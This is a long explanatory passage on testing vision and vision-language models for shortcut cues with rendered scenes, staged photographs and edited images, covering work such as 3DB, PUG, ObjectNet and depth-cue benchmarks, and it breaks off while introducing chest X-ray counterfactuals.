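# Using rendering engines to test which visual cues vision models rely on

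## How a renderer makes an image and what counts as a shortcut

A rendering engine, or renderer, is a program that produces an image from a description of a three-dimensional scene. Film studios, game developers and architects use renderers to make pictures of things that need not exist, and computer vision researchers use them to test vision models. A vision model is typically a neural network that takes in an image and returns a label such as "cow" or "teapot". It learns the task from a large collection of example images, and nobody specifies which properties of an image it should use. To recognize a cow, it may use the animal's outline, the pattern of its coat, the field it stands in, or some mixture of these. With a renderer, a researcher can change the lighting, or an object's pose or surface, while keeping the rest of the scene the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.

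Researchers disagree about how much rendering experiments show about the cues vision models rely on. The experiments are meant to expose shortcuts, which are cues that lead a model to right answers on its training images but wrong ones when conditions change. Whether they succeed depends partly on what a renderer does when someone changes a setting.

### From scene to pixels

Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Rendering*, a survey, write the renderer as a function with four kinds of input:

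x = R(geometry, material, light, camera)

Here x is the image, a grid of colour values. Geometry means the shapes and positions of the surfaces, which most programs store as meshes of small triangles. Material means how each surface reflects light, including its colour, its roughness and whether it is metallic. The light settings give the position, brightness and colour of lamps or sky, and the camera settings fix the viewpoint and the field of view. All of these inputs are values in a file that a researcher can edit separately. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) includes a row of renders with identical geometry and lighting, where changing only the material values makes the surface look like leather, ceramic, wood or chromium.

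Most photorealistic renderers compute R by ray tracing, which a chapter of the textbook for the renderer pbrt, *Photorealistic Rendering and the Ray-Tracing Algorithm*, takes apart step by step. For each point in the image the program sends a ray from the camera into the scene and finds the first surface that the ray meets. It then has to work out how much light reaches that spot. For a small lamp of power Φ that shines equally in all directions, at distance r from a patch of surface tilted by an angle θ away from it, the power arriving per unit of area is

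Φ cos θ / (4πr²)

Doubling the distance from the lamp to the patch cuts the light to a quarter, and turning the patch from facing the lamp to 60 degrees away halves it. The program then sends a second ray from the patch towards the lamp. If that ray hits something on the way, the patch is in shadow and the lamp adds nothing. Next, the program uses a function for the material to calculate how much of the light arriving from one direction the surface reflects in another. Chalk scatters light almost evenly, while polished metal reflects most of it at the mirror angle. The program adds up the light from all the lamps to get the pixel's colour.

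Or nearly. Light also bounces, so a white wall beside a red carpet looks faintly pink. To include this, the program has to count light arriving at the patch from every direction, whether or not there is a lamp there. The rendering equation states the full sum:

Lₒ(p, ωₒ) = Lₑ(p, ωₒ) + ∫ f(p, ωₒ, ωᵢ) Lᵢ(p, ωᵢ) |cos θᵢ| dωᵢ

The left side is the light that leaves point p in direction ωₒ, towards the camera. It equals the light that p itself emits, Lₑ, plus the light Lᵢ arriving from each direction ωᵢ, weighted by the material f and by the tilt of the surface. The light arriving at p left some other point, so the equation has to hold everywhere in the scene at once. Exact solutions exist only for the simplest scenes, and much of the difference between renderers comes from how they approximate the integral.

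Path tracers approximate it by sampling. They follow many randomly chosen paths along which light could have bounced to the camera, and average the results. An image made from few paths is grainy, and adding more reduces the grain. Cycles, a renderer in the free 3D program Blender, works this way, as does Mitsuba. Mitsuba 3's *Getting started* guide describes it as a research system for simulating light in both directions, "forward" from scene to image and "inverse" from image to scene.

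That is usually too slow for game engines, which have to draw dozens of images a second. They rely on rasterization instead. The program projects every triangle onto the image plane, keeps the nearest one at each pixel, and shades it. This procedure doesn't follow light from one object to another, so shadows, reflections and bounced light each need a separate approximation, and these approximations have flaws. Blender's *Limitations* page for EEVEE, its fast renderer, lists many of them. For some effects, EEVEE's only record of the scene is the depth of the front-most surface at each pixel. Objects outside the frame or behind other objects therefore contribute nothing to these effects, which disappear at the border of the image. Light can also leak through thin walls. A person might never notice these flaws, but someone who moves a vase slightly left in such a program, as a test, may also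 delete its reflection without meaning to.

Whether an image relies on shortcuts depends more on the rendering method than on the product. Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine, also has a slow path-tracing mode, which Epic Games' *Path Tracer in Unreal Engine* recommends as a ground truth for checking the fast modes. Even that mode caps the number of bounces, limits very bright samples, which loses some light, and has an optional filter that removes grain. Speed matters to researchers because a thorough test needs many images. *PUG* (2023) is a family of image datasets that researchers at Meta and two Canadian institutes made with Unreal Engine. Rendering each 512-by-512-pixel image took about one second on a single graphics processor, and rendering some 200,000 images took about an hour on 64 of them.

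### Shortcuts

Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model that has learned to detect grass will label most of them correctly but fail when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of failure its usual name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test images resembling the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. The paper also calls the cue that the rule uses, here the grass, a shortcut feature. It is more convenient to call the cue itself the shortcut when asking what a model relies on.

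The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows three photographs with the labels a commercial service gave them. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third photograph, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

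Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Developers usually split their images at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets have about the same share of grassy cows. If the rules "say cow if there is grass" and "say cow if there is a cow-shaped animal" give different answers on two images in every hundred, their accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points. A larger test set would measure that difference more precisely but would not make it bigger. If the rules never disagree on images of this kind, adding more of them won't help tell the rules apart. Average accuracy gives developers no reason to suspect the grass, but a developer who already suspects it can check the images on which the rules disagree, provided there are enough of them.

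Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a toy problem, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A model could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. New images with shapes of random size would rule out counting, and new images with the shapes in other corners would rule out position. Ruling out each alternative to shape takes a different change to the images, and the experimenter has to think of the alternative before making that change.

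Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Grass is weak evidence for a cow but quite good evidence for farmland. People use context too, and recognise things faster where they expect them. So a case against a model that uses the background must also show that the background will mislead it somewhere that matters.

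### Observing and intervening

The three cow photographs suggest that grass was the cue, but they don't establish it. The cow on the beach may also have been further from the camera, lit differently, or facing another way, and any of these could be why the model failed to label it a cow. More photographs of the same sort may not help. If people tend to photograph beach cows from a distance, the effects of distance and sand will be just as hard to separate with a thousand such pictures as with one.

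Observing that two things go together is different from acting on one of them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is observation, written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has seen x. For example, a shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss too. The second level is intervention, written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that someone has set x. Sales records alone cannot show what will happen if the shop doubles a price, because earlier price rises happened under different circumstances.

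In the cow example, P(correct | beach) is a model's accuracy on the photographs people happened to take of cows on beaches. P(correct | do(beach)) is its accuracy when someone puts cows on beaches regardless of where they would otherwise have been photographed. The two are equal if nothing else that affects the answer varies with the background, which is hard to check in a collection of existing photographs.

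Pearl's third level is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps the three levels and labels them seeing, doing and imagining. Experiments on people cannot settle third-level questions directly. A doctor who has given a patient a drug cannot observe the same patient on the same day without it, so researchers running a drug trial compare groups and report an average.

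With a virtual scene one can go back. *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (2022) spells out what a counterfactual image requires: all the background circumstances of the original stay fixed, one thing changes, and the rest follows from that change by fixed rules. In a photograph most of those circumstances are unknown. In a rendered scene they are in the file, and the renderer supplies the rules. If s is the complete description of a scene with a cow in a pasture, then

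x = R(s) and x′ = R(s with the background set to beach)

are two images of the same cow, in the same pose, from the same camera. If a model labels x correctly and x′ wrongly, the change of background caused the error, at least for this cow in this pose. (With a path tracer one should fix the random numbers too, or use enough paths for the grain to vanish, since otherwise two renders of an unchanged scene will differ slightly.)

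A factor is a named scene setting that the renderer exposes, such as light direction, pose, surface material or background. *PUG* uses the word a little more loosely, for any distinctive attribute that describes the data. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool that uses rendered scenes to find vision models' weaknesses, calls the adjustable transformations "controls". A rendered intervention sets one factor to a new value, holds the other settings fixed and renders the scene again. The two images form a matched pair. Only one setting differs between them, but several visible features can change. Moving the sun, for example, changes shadows, highlights and contrast together, so knowing which factor caused an error isn't enough to know which cue did.

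### Video, world models and the step to real images

To make a video, the renderer needs a physics engine, a program that stores each object's position, velocity, mass and other physical properties. The physics engine computes how gravity and collisions move the objects over each short time step. If sₜ is the state of the scene at step t, the physics engine computes sₜ₊₁ from sₜ, and the renderer turns each state into a frame.

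This adds factors that a still image does not show. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) describes a set of simulated scenes in which the researchers deleted one object, moved it, rescaled it or changed its mass, and then ran the simulation again from the start. The first three changes are visible in the opening frame. When only the mass changes, the two videos in a matched pair begin with the same picture and differ only later in how things move, for instance when a heavier ball knocks a block further than the original ball did.

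Videos of this kind are useful for testing world models, which predict how a scene will develop, either as video or as an internal representation. The same method applies to these models. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes tests that change a position or a velocity, simulate the next moment again, and check a model's prediction against both the original and altered outcomes.

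Results from a matched pair apply to rendered images, but most people who test a vision model want to know how it will behave on photographs. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a model's behaviour on rendered images and on photographs of corresponding scenes. Leclerc and colleagues made it a design requirement that their tool's findings not depend on artefacts of the simulation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shortcut learning can itself cause the gap, when a system trained in a simulator adapts to details that only the simulator has.

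## The case for testing vision models with rendered scenes

Researchers test vision models with rendered scenes, even though renders differ from photographs, because the object, place, light and viewpoint tend to vary together in photographs. Cows, for example, appear more often in pastures than on beaches. With a renderer, researchers can create the missing pictures, such as a cow on a beach at dusk, and control what else changes.

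For an image set called PUG: Animals, the *PUG* team rendered 70 animals against each of 64 backgrounds, in every combination of size, texture and camera angle. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the team argues, one can "rigorously say that the failure is caused by the change in context background". With photographs, the elephant would differ as well as the background.

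Nobody has to label rendered images by hand, either, because the scene file already records what is in the picture and where. A renderer can also show scenes that are rare or would be dangerous to photograph, such as a bus lying on its side in the road.

### Buses in strange poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3 on scenes of this kind. Inception-v3 is a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The researchers bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, judging them by Inception-v3's answers on ordinary views and by comparison with photographs. All 30 were things found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. With the objects upright and seen from ordinary angles, Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the renders correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own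 test photographs. The researchers then placed each object at random positions and angles in front of a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of these images correctly.

Some of that drop is due to distance. The random positions reached far back into the scene, where an object looks small, and most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera. In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from poses that the model had labelled correctly and changing one setting at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees could make the model mislabel the object. They also trained a classifier on renders that the model had mislabelled, but this did not help it much with other objects of the same classes.

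### Testing a classifier with 3DB

Alcorn and colleagues wrote their software mainly to study pose. Leclerc and colleagues wanted a tool that would work for almost any setting in a scene. Their tool, 3DB, divides the work into five steps.

First, the user collects meshes of objects that the model should recognise, and panoramic images that surround and light them. Second, the user chooses the controls, such as the object's orientation, its distance from the camera and the zoom. Some controls change the scene before rendering, and others, such as blur, change the finished image. Third, a search policy picks which combinations to render, since there are usually far too many to render them all. One simple policy works through a regular grid of values. Fourth, the user loads the model. Fifth, 3DB runs the model on every image and logs the prediction along with all the scene's settings. A dashboard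 lets the user break down accuracy by any setting, or by two at once.

The log of each image's settings is a large part of the appeal. After an experiment on backgrounds, a researcher can sort the same images by zoom to study its effect. With photographs, the researcher would first have to estimate the zoom in each one.

Leclerc and colleagues tried the tool on ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier that was also trained on ImageNet and labels 69.8% of its test photographs correctly. They used 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes, including a banana, a hammer, a teapot and a coffee mug. To study the effect of backgrounds, they rendered these objects at random positions, angles and sizes in 20 environments. Average accuracy in an environment called "gray pier" was a fifth of that in one called "factory yard". Accuracy on the orange and the lemon depended much more on the background than accuracy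 on the tennis ball did.

The same objects appeared in both places, so the choice of objects can't explain the fivefold difference. Lighting might explain some of it, because each panorama also lights the object. Moving a lemon from the factory yard to the pier therefore changes both the background and the lighting. The difference is a good measure of how much the environment matters, but it does not show how much of that effect is due to the background.

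The mug was the only object the researchers tested in all 408 environments they had downloaded. Accuracy was highest in environments tagged "skies", "field" and "mountain", and lowest in those tagged "indoor", "city" and "building". The best backgrounds were plain and the worst were cluttered. Leclerc and colleagues measured clutter by counting edges in the background, and found that accuracy fell as clutter rose. In some scenes the model seemed to detect objects that weren't there. For example, its second most common label for the mug was "birdhouse" by a pond and "traffic light" on a sidewalk. The model did depend on the background, but not in the way the example of the cow on the beach suggests, which would have made the mug easiest to recognize indoors, where people keep mugs.

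Accuracy hardly changed as the baseball and the tennis ball turned, since a ball looks much the same from every side, but it varied widely with the drill's orientation. The tool can also vary two factors together to reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. For example, the model usually recognised the orange at twofold zoom but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing zoom alone and averaging over backgrounds would have hidden this failure.

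Leclerc and colleagues also used 3DB to render objects with animal-skin textures, and they recreated some of the rendered scenes in a real studio to see whether the model failed there too.

### What was in the mug

The coffee mug is the best example of using a renderer to follow up a suspicion. For each image, 3DB can record which spot on the object's surface each pixel shows. Leclerc and colleagues first used these records to make a heatmap of the mug, colouring each part by the model's accuracy on the images in which that part was visible. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible.

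The heatmap doesn't show why. A view into a mug is also a view from above, which shortens the sides and may hide the handle, and either change could cause a classifier to misidentify the mug. But the researchers also noticed that most mugs in ImageNet had coffee in them. They thought the model might have learned to use the coffee as a cue, and the rendered mug had none.

To test this, they wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. They limited the search to viewpoints that showed the inside of the mug and rendered a grid of mixtures from each one. The mug, the camera and the room stay the same within each grid, and only the liquid changes.

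At 79.3% of the viewpoints, changing the liquid was enough to change the model's label at least once. The changes also fitted the hypothesis. The model was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and its answers shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle" as the researchers mixed in water or milk. One researcher went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

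This result probably could not have come from existing photographs, since few of them show mugs full of milk. Someone could run a small version of the experiment by photographing real mugs of milk, but repeating it from hundreds of angles would be tedious.

The result is narrower than it may sound, partly because the model was bad at recognising this mug to begin with. It got the mug right only 13.4% of the time in an easy pose on a plain white background, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. Many of the label changes may therefore have been from one wrong answer to another. The experiment also compared different liquids with each other, so it does not directly measure how much of the original dip in accuracy came from the mug being empty. Coffee is also dark while milk is white, so the model may have learned something about coffee, or only that mugs tend to have a dark disc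 at the top. Either would count as a shortcut, because a mug of milk is still a mug, but a developer trying to fix the model would want to know which it was.

### Building a scene up in steps

A vision-language model can fail in more ways than a classifier, which only has to name an object, because it takes in text as well as an image and people ask it about whole scenes. If a model picks the wrong caption for a picture of an elephant to the left of a camel, it may have confused left and right, or it may have failed to recognise the camel.

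*PUG* also points out that models can answer some questions in existing tests without looking at the picture. For example, one test shows a horse eating grass and asks the model to choose between "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse".

PUG: SPAR is a set of 43,560 rendered images in which scenes become more complicated one step at a time. The first step shows only a background, and the model has to pick the right caption out of ten. The second adds a single animal, and with 32 animals and ten backgrounds there are 320 possible captions. The third adds the animal's position, for instance left or right, which doubles the captions to 640. The next step has two animals (5,120 captions), and the one after that adds their positions (10,240). In the last step the animals also have unusual surfaces, so the model must tell a blue elephant and a red camel from a red elephant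 and a blue camel. The step at which a model starts to fail is a good indication of what it cannot do.

Most of the models could match the backgrounds. They differed a lot in how well they recognised a single animal, and they did much worse with two animals than with one. Every model's accuracy fell considerably when it also had to identify a single animal's position. Part of this last drop would occur even if recognition were no worse, because a model that always recognises the animal but guesses its position will be right only half the time.

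The team therefore ran a second test with only two captions per image, the right one and a "hard negative", which has the same words with the positions or textures swapped. For example, an elephant to the left of a camel becomes a camel to the left of an elephant. Guessing gives 50%. The ten models could recognise a desert, and in many cases an elephant, but they scored only between 46.7% and 52.0% on whether a single animal was on the left or right. With two animals they scored between 53.2% and 56.2%, and with swapped textures between 49.9% and 57.3%. They did a little better at telling top from bottom, where the highest score was 66.9%.

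The team then trained one of them, CLIP, on about 250,000 more renders with captions describing positions and textures. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Its average score rose by eight points on the benchmark with the horse and the grass. On PUG: SPAR, its score for identifying whether one animal was on the left or right went from 49.8% to 50.8%. Anyone using only the older benchmark would have thought that the training had worked.

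PUG: SPAR also had a flaw. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) noticed that animals on the left were blue or grassy and animals on the right were red or stone, so a model could work out an animal's texture from its position. A renderer separates two factors only if the person using it varies them separately. But such mistakes are easy to fix when one controls the scenes, and they built a corrected set, PUG: SPARE, with the textures shuffled. CLIP chose the right caption 51% of the time on the original set and 50% on the corrected one, so the flaw had not helped it.

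Koishigarina and colleagues also narrowed down where the failure occurs. CLIP turns the image and the caption into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the texture of a particular animal from the image embedding alone. On the corrected set it was right 95% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. A similar classifier for the caption embeddings was right almost every time. Both embeddings therefore contained the information about which animal had which texture, but it was lost when CLIP compared them. PUG: SPAR had correctly identified the kind of question that CLIP gets wrong, but it could not show which part of CLIP was responsible. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the scores that CLIP does not detect which animal is blue.

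### Where newer models stand

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models do much better on simple questions about left and right. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, showed ten vision-language models pictures of two or three coloured shapes. Five made no mistakes, even when the researchers swapped the shapes or reversed the question. These were flat drawings, not renders, but *Lost in Space?* (2026) describes a similar result for photographs, with GPT-5 and the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family scoring close to perfect.

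Researchers now use harder scenes and have better tools for making them. *InfiniBench* (Wang, Xue and Gao, 2025) presents a program that turns a written description into a video of a 3D scene and lets the user set the scene's complexity. *SpaRRTa* (2026) describes a test made with Unreal Engine 5 in which some questions take the viewpoint of a person standing in the scene. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) compares scenes containing a sphere and a cube with scenes containing a sphere and a dog. A dog has a front and a back, so this helps check whether models rely on the symmetry of the objects.

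Several of the most informative recent tests are about depth. In a photograph, many cues usually show which of two things is nearer. The nearer one tends to be larger and lower in the picture, and it may cover part of the other. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) examined 100 images sampled from an earlier test, mostly photographs, and found that four such cues were each present in 60 to 80% of them. This overlap makes it hard to tell which cue a model uses.

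Liu and colleagues' own test starts from a scene with no depth cues. Five objects of the same kind stand on a flat surface. One is larger than the others and further away (or smaller and nearer), and the camera is positioned so that all five look equally distant. The researchers then add one or two of nine cues, such as haze, a raised camera that makes nearer objects appear lower in the picture, or a lamp that makes near objects cast shadows on far ones. The task is to identify whether the odd object is nearer or further than the rest. Twelve vision-language models scored between 47% and 56%, and the researchers judged none of them to be better than chance. When early trials included "not sure" as an option, the models gave that answer almost every time. But these were mostly small or older models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models.

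In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) made the cues disagree with the true depth instead of removing them. They rendered pairs of objects and varied each object's size and height in the picture without changing which was nearer. When both cues pointed to the nearer object, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time. When height in the picture pointed to the wrong object, it was right only 42.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4%. Larger models also had the problem, and the same pattern appeared, more weakly, in photographs.

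Zou and Marttinen could read the correct order from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representation of the two objects in 99.0% of the misleading scenes, so its failure, like CLIP's, was not simply perceptual. When they strengthened that signal inside the model, its accuracy on those scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. The same change helped some other models much less.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested three newer and stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The scenes show coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor, and the model has to say whether a statement about them is true. One statement is that a pink cube would fit between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, so the cube looks too wide, but it is also much closer to the camera. On the floor, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12,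 so it would fit easily. All three models answered that it would not fit, but they all answered correctly when Dan gave them a map of the same scene from above.

The test covers five relations: whether one object is closer than another, whether it is taller, whether two objects touch, whether one is between two others, and whether one would fit through a gap. For each relation, Dan names a cue that a model could read straight off the picture, such as width in pixels, and balances the statements so that the cue is right exactly half the time. The measure is

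gap = P(correct | cue right) − P(correct | cue wrong)

A model that ignores the cue should have a gap near zero, and one that follows it blindly has a gap of 100 points. On the scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of the statements where the cue was right and on 61% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. The results for these scenes were:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, all five relations | Gap without "between" and "touching" | Gap for "fits" |
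|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 21.3 points | 11.7 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 35.0 points | 27.2 points | 65 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 24.7 points | 20.6 points | 45 points |

The fourth column is there because "touching" and "between" are less clear-cut. Whenever two objects touch but the cue is wrong, a third object hides the place where they meet, and many of the misleading "between" statements are borderline. A model might get these wrong because they are hard, not because it follows the cue. The textures in PUG: SPAR posed the same kind of problem, and again the scene files made it possible to spot. The "fits" statements don't have this problem, and their gap remained large (24 to 56 points) after Dan adjusted for scene difficulty.

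The models ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning helped. At the high setting, Claude Opus 5.5's gap for "fits" fell from 32 points to 10, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading "fits" statements rose from 33% to 57%. When given the objects' coordinates and a numerical definition of each relation, the models answered 99 to 100% of the questions correctly, so their errors come from working out the layout of the scene from the picture. Dan did not test people on the same pictures, and people also tend to underestimate depth, so it is unclear how much better a person would do.

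When Dan placed objects at random, four of the five cues were right 82 to 99% of the time. A model that relies on these cues will usually do well, so ordinary tests will not reveal that reliance. The three models scored between 95% and 98% on the depth questions of CV-Bench, an existing benchmark of room and street photographs and some synthetic interiors. One cue for these questions is that the object lower in the picture is nearer. It was wrong in only 88 of the 600 images, but those images accounted for 60 to 82% of each model's errors. Anyone studying this cue with CV-Bench would have those 88 images and would have to search for more, whereas Dan could render them.

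## The case for testing with photographs and edited photographs

Many researchers would rather test a vision model on photographs, because that is what the model will be used on. When a classifier mislabels a rendered mug, the cause may be the mug's pose or something about the render. The classifier that Leclerc and colleagues tested was much worse at recognising their rendered mug, even in an easy pose, than photographs of mugs. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, object that users of 3DB must first get a 3D model of whatever they want to test, and that rendered scenes often don't look like photographs.

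The advantage of a renderer is control, but researchers can add control to photographs too. They can tell people how to take the photographs, label what varies in existing ones, or use a generative model to change only one thing in a photograph.

### Staging the photographs

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph household objects at home. Each worker picked an object they owned from a short list, then received instructions with a randomly chosen room (from four), camera angle (from three) and rotation (from 50). A box overlaid on the phone's camera view, with labels such as "front" and "top", showed how to turn the object. Workers saw no example pictures, because these might have steered them towards one kind of chair, for example.

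ObjectNet chooses a chair's position at random, whereas in ordinary photographs it depends on where people keep chairs and what they think makes a good picture. As in a drug trial, the results are averages over groups rather than comparisons of matched pairs. Workers spent about a minute and a half on each object and earned ten dollars an hour, so a photograph cost roughly 25 cents in wages, but the researchers had to discard almost half of the photographs. Nearly a quarter of the workers' pictures were photographs of a screen. The final collection has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

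On those 113 classes, six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. In a preliminary test, people recognised about 95% of the objects.

To find out which controls mattered, the researchers broke down one model's results by room, camera angle and rotation. The gap between the best and worst setting was about 15 points for room, 15 for camera angle and 20 for rotation. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging over classes. Within a class, some room will always come out best, even if rooms make no difference. Each class has about 160 photographs, or only about 40 per room, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a gap of about ten points.

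Retraining gives better evidence. If ObjectNet were hard only because phone snapshots look unfamiliar, a model should adapt after seeing a few of them. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per class, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 per class it reached 50%. This suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the drop, perhaps much of it, but not all.

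Random assignment did not remove every correlation. Barbu and colleagues note that people tend to hold some objects while photographing them, that some classes come mostly in certain colours, and that some objects are hard to balance at odd angles. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the collection is also biased because it contains only movable indoor objects that many people own. Because of that restriction, this method could not have produced the image of the cow on the beach.

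### Labelling what varies

Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, started from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Trained annotators compared each one with three typical photographs of the same class and ticked which of 16 factors made it different. The factors include pose, background, colour, texture, size and whether something blocks the view. The annotators also described the differences in words, which the researchers used to pick one main factor per photograph. For each factor they then calculated

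error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with that factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 2 means the model makes mistakes twice as often as usual. One vision transformer, a common type of neural network, was 84% accurate overall. Its ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, blocked objects, and unusual breeds or subtypes, so it got about a third of those photographs wrong. The researchers examined 2,200 models and found much the same strengths and weaknesses throughout.

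Pose was among the factors that caused the least trouble, which is surprising because Alcorn and colleagues could make a classifier fail by turning an object ten degrees. This is probably because ImageNet contains few strange poses. Annotators ticked "pose" for about 80% of the photographs, so the label usually means something as ordinary as a dog facing left. Labels can only show the effects of variation that somebody has photographed, and photographs of strange poses, such as a bus lying on its side, are rare.

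Some factors are also rare. Brighter light was the main factor in only 45 of the 50,000 photographs, and another object blocking the view was the main factor in 80. Other factors overlap, as when an unusual subtype also has an unusual shape. ImageNet's labels are least accurate for the factors on which models do worst, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

The labels are more reliable for comparing models that differ in one known way. Idrissi and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, varying only the strength of random colour changes to the training images. Stronger changes made the network better at handling unusual colours but worse at unusual poses. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed this side effect.

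### Editing one attribute

Editing a photograph comes closest to changing one thing in a rendered scene, because it produces a pair of images meant to differ in one respect. This is usually done with a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps, guided by a caption.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole process. One model captions a photograph, and a language model then changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (a photo might become a painting). The program runs a diffusion model backwards to find the noise that would recreate the photograph, then forwards again with the new caption. It reuses some of the model's internal values from the original to preserve the layout. Filters drop captions that alter the thing to be recognised,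 and images that don't fit their new caption.

The researchers tried this on 15 ImageNet classes for which models are known to rely on context. Four classifiers lost between 4.2 and 8.0 points of accuracy on the edited images. When the researchers passed the photographs through the same process without changing the caption, accuracy moved by at most 0.4 points, so traces left by the diffusion model did not cause the drop. In one photograph, a ResNet-50 stopped recognising a dog sled when the huskies pulling it were replaced with schnauzers, an edit that required no 3D model.

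Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited images and judged that the original label no longer fitted about 5% of them. Even this small share matters, because the drops in accuracy are also small. If a model had classified four in five of the affected photographs correctly before the edit, the faulty labels alone would lower its measured accuracy by about four percentage points.

Vendrow and colleagues generated new images instead of editing old ones, and showed how misleading this can be. They asked a diffusion model for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of the plates. The grass may not have been to blame, because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them and the generated plates were almost all empty.

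The researchers left the diffusion model unchanged and searched for a new "word", a list of numbers, that would make it produce plates more like ImageNet's. In images made with this word, moving the plates to the grass lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 90% to 75%, while emptying them lowered it to 6%. The researchers then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the photographs confirmed that the missing food caused the drop. The classifier relied on food to recognise plates, much as the one in the 3DB experiment may have relied on coffee to recognise mugs.

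*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel. If an edit spills over an object's outline, the pixel labels become wrong, a problem the researchers call "edits leakage". To limit it, their program restores the original content outside a mask of the object at every step. To move or shrink an object, the program shifts or rescales its pixels and uses a diffusion model to fill the hole.

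They scored 13 models by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. The averages for appearance edits were:

| Images | Edits of Pascal VOC photographs | Edits of COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recreated without a change | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| New colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| New weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| New style | 76.2 | 35.6 |
| New material | 60.0 | 39.2 |

Changing the material did by far the most damage in one collection of photographs but less than changing the weather or the style in the other, so a ranking of factors from one collection may not hold for another. The program also discards pixels where a reference model's error is more than twice or less than half the average for that kind of object. This removes faulty edits, but probably some real failures too.

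### A planted shortcut in chest X-rays

If edited images suggest that an ordinary classifier relies on grass, researchers usually can't check the result, because they don't know which cues the classifier actually uses. They can test this kind of audit by training classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, a misleading correlation whose strength they set. A sound audit should find little reliance on the shortcut where the correlation is weak and more where it is strong. An audit that always reports reliance, or never does, would fail this test.

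In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on classifiers for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The planted shortcut was the view. In a PA image, the X-rays pass through the patient from back to front, usually with the patient standing. In an AP image, they pass from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. A good classifier should find the fluid in either view.

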